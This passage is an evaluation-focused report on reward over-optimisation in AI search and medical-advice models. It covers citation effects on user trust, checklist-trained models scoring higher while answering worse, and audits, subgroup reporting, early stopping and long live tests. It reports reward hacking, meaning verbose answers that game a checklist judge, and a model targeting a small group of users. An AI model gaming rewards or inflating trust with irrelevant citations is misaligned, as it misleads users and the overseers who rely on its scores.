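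The researchers added the number of citations of each type to a Bradley-Terry model of the votes. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. In an otherwise even contest, a one-unit advantage on the paper's normalised scale would raise the chance of winning to 57.2% for supporting citations and 56.7% for irrelevant ones. Contradicting citations had no statistically significant effect, possibly because users overlooked them or because there were too few to detect an effect.

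The analysis is correlational. Answers with many irrelevant citations may also be longer or more comprehensive, and users in the study preferred longer answers. Still, a reward model trained on these votes would probably reward irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones. Irrelevant citations are also easier to produce, so this would create the kind of imbalance that Li, Woo and colleagues found in mathematics.

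In a randomised experiment reported in *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed AI search results to a representative sample of 4,927 American adults. References increased participants' trust in the results by the same amount when the links were broken or invented as when they were valid. Participants who trusted the results more also spent less time evaluating them.

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) found the opposite for random citations, with participants trusting answers less when the citations were random than when they were valid. It also found that participants trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. The studies' results may differ because a random citation often looks out of place, while an invented link can appear to fit. If so, readers reject obviously wrong citations but are easily misled by plausible ones. Users' votes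 therefore can't replace opening the cited page and comparing it with the claim.

### Audits that play no part in training

A reward can rise while the answers get worse, even when it consists of sensible criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives an example from medical advice. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with a checklist for each question, and an AI judge added up points for the items that each answer satisfied. They then tested the model on criteria written by practising clinicians and not used in training.

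| Model | Score on checklists | Score on held-out clinicians' criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Trained on summed checklist points | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Trained on grouped items | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Judged only by its checklist scores, the trained model had improved, but its answers were about four times as long as before. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", it replied with over 10,000 characters and failed both of the clinicians' criteria for that case, one of which was not to bury a referral in verbose text.

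The last row shows the effect of a partial gate, which grouped related items and gave a group points only if the answer satisfied all of them and avoided a specified failure, such as delaying urgent care. This change to the reward recovered more than a third of the loss, but the model still did much worse on the clinicians' criteria than before training, so the separate test remained necessary.

The independence of the judge mattered as well as the independence of the criteria. An AI judge from the same family as the one used in training found a smaller decline. Even the main test used an AI model to apply the clinicians' criteria, so it cannot fully replace having clinicians read the answers. The clinicians who read the discharge summaries, for example, caught contradictions that training had not reduced.

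These studies are good evidence that independent audits find problems the reward misses. They don't measure whether companies that run audits end up with more accurate products, which depends on what the companies do with the results.

Audits also have to be large to detect changes in rare errors. Auditors would need to check roughly 2,300 answers from each system to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in serious errors from 2% to 1% of answers. Kuaishou's inspection of 200 shopping queries was too small to detect a change of that size.

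Developers can also run a test that takes less work, before training begins. In the medical study, the researchers edited answers to 300 cases and recorded how the summed reward changed. Naming an extra item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. A harmless paraphrase changed the reward by about one point, roughly as much as deleting that advice. A developer of a search system could similarly add a false claim to an otherwise good answer and check whether the reward falls substantially.

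### Results for different groups of users

Averages can hide harm to a small group, such as the 2% of simulated users the model targeted in Williams and colleagues' experiment. Li and Aral's results suggest that real users also differ in how easily they are misled. References raised trust more among people without a college degree than among graduates, and invalid links raised it as much as valid ones.

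This is a good reason to report accuracy separately for different groups, but there is little evidence yet on how well that works. RedNote and Kuaishou report results by subject area or part of an app, not accuracy by type of user. A random audit of 1,000 answers would include only about 20 for a group that makes up 2% of users, so auditors would have to sample small groups deliberately. They would also have to know which groups to look for, and a model may respond to a combination of traits that no one thought to check.

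### When to stop training

Early stopping has better support, at least as a way to limit over-optimisation, since heavy training made summaries worse with both RLHF and DPO.

There is less direct evidence that stopping training early protects accuracy, and it can remove the benefits of training along with the harm. In the medical study, a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model restored the score on the clinicians' criteria only when it had stopped the model from learning. A gated reward may make it easier to choose when to stop. In SearchLLM's training curves, scores on the required checks rose first and richness improved later, so stopping a little too early would mainly reduce usefulness.

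Developers need a measure other than the training reward to decide when to stop training. They can, for example, audit each saved version of the model. If they pick the best of 20 versions by audit score, though, they are selecting partly for luck and for errors that the auditors miss. They then need a new set of questions to estimate the chosen version's accuracy fairly.

### Longer live tests

Most of the live tests so far were too short to show how people react when they discover an answer was wrong. Kuaishou, for example, tested its survey-trained ranker for seven days. A company can learn more by keeping a small, randomly chosen group on the old system for several months and comparing its return visits, complaints and refunds with those of users on the new one.

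Long tests are still a recommended safeguard for accuracy rather than a tested one. Amazon's experience with pop-up advertisements shows that harm can take months to appear, but that harm was annoyance, which customers notice for themselves. A long test would eventually catch false product descriptions, because customers see the product when it arrives, but it might never catch a false summary of a council meeting if few readers learn what the council decided. To count such errors, the company would have to check samples of what both test groups read against the original documents.
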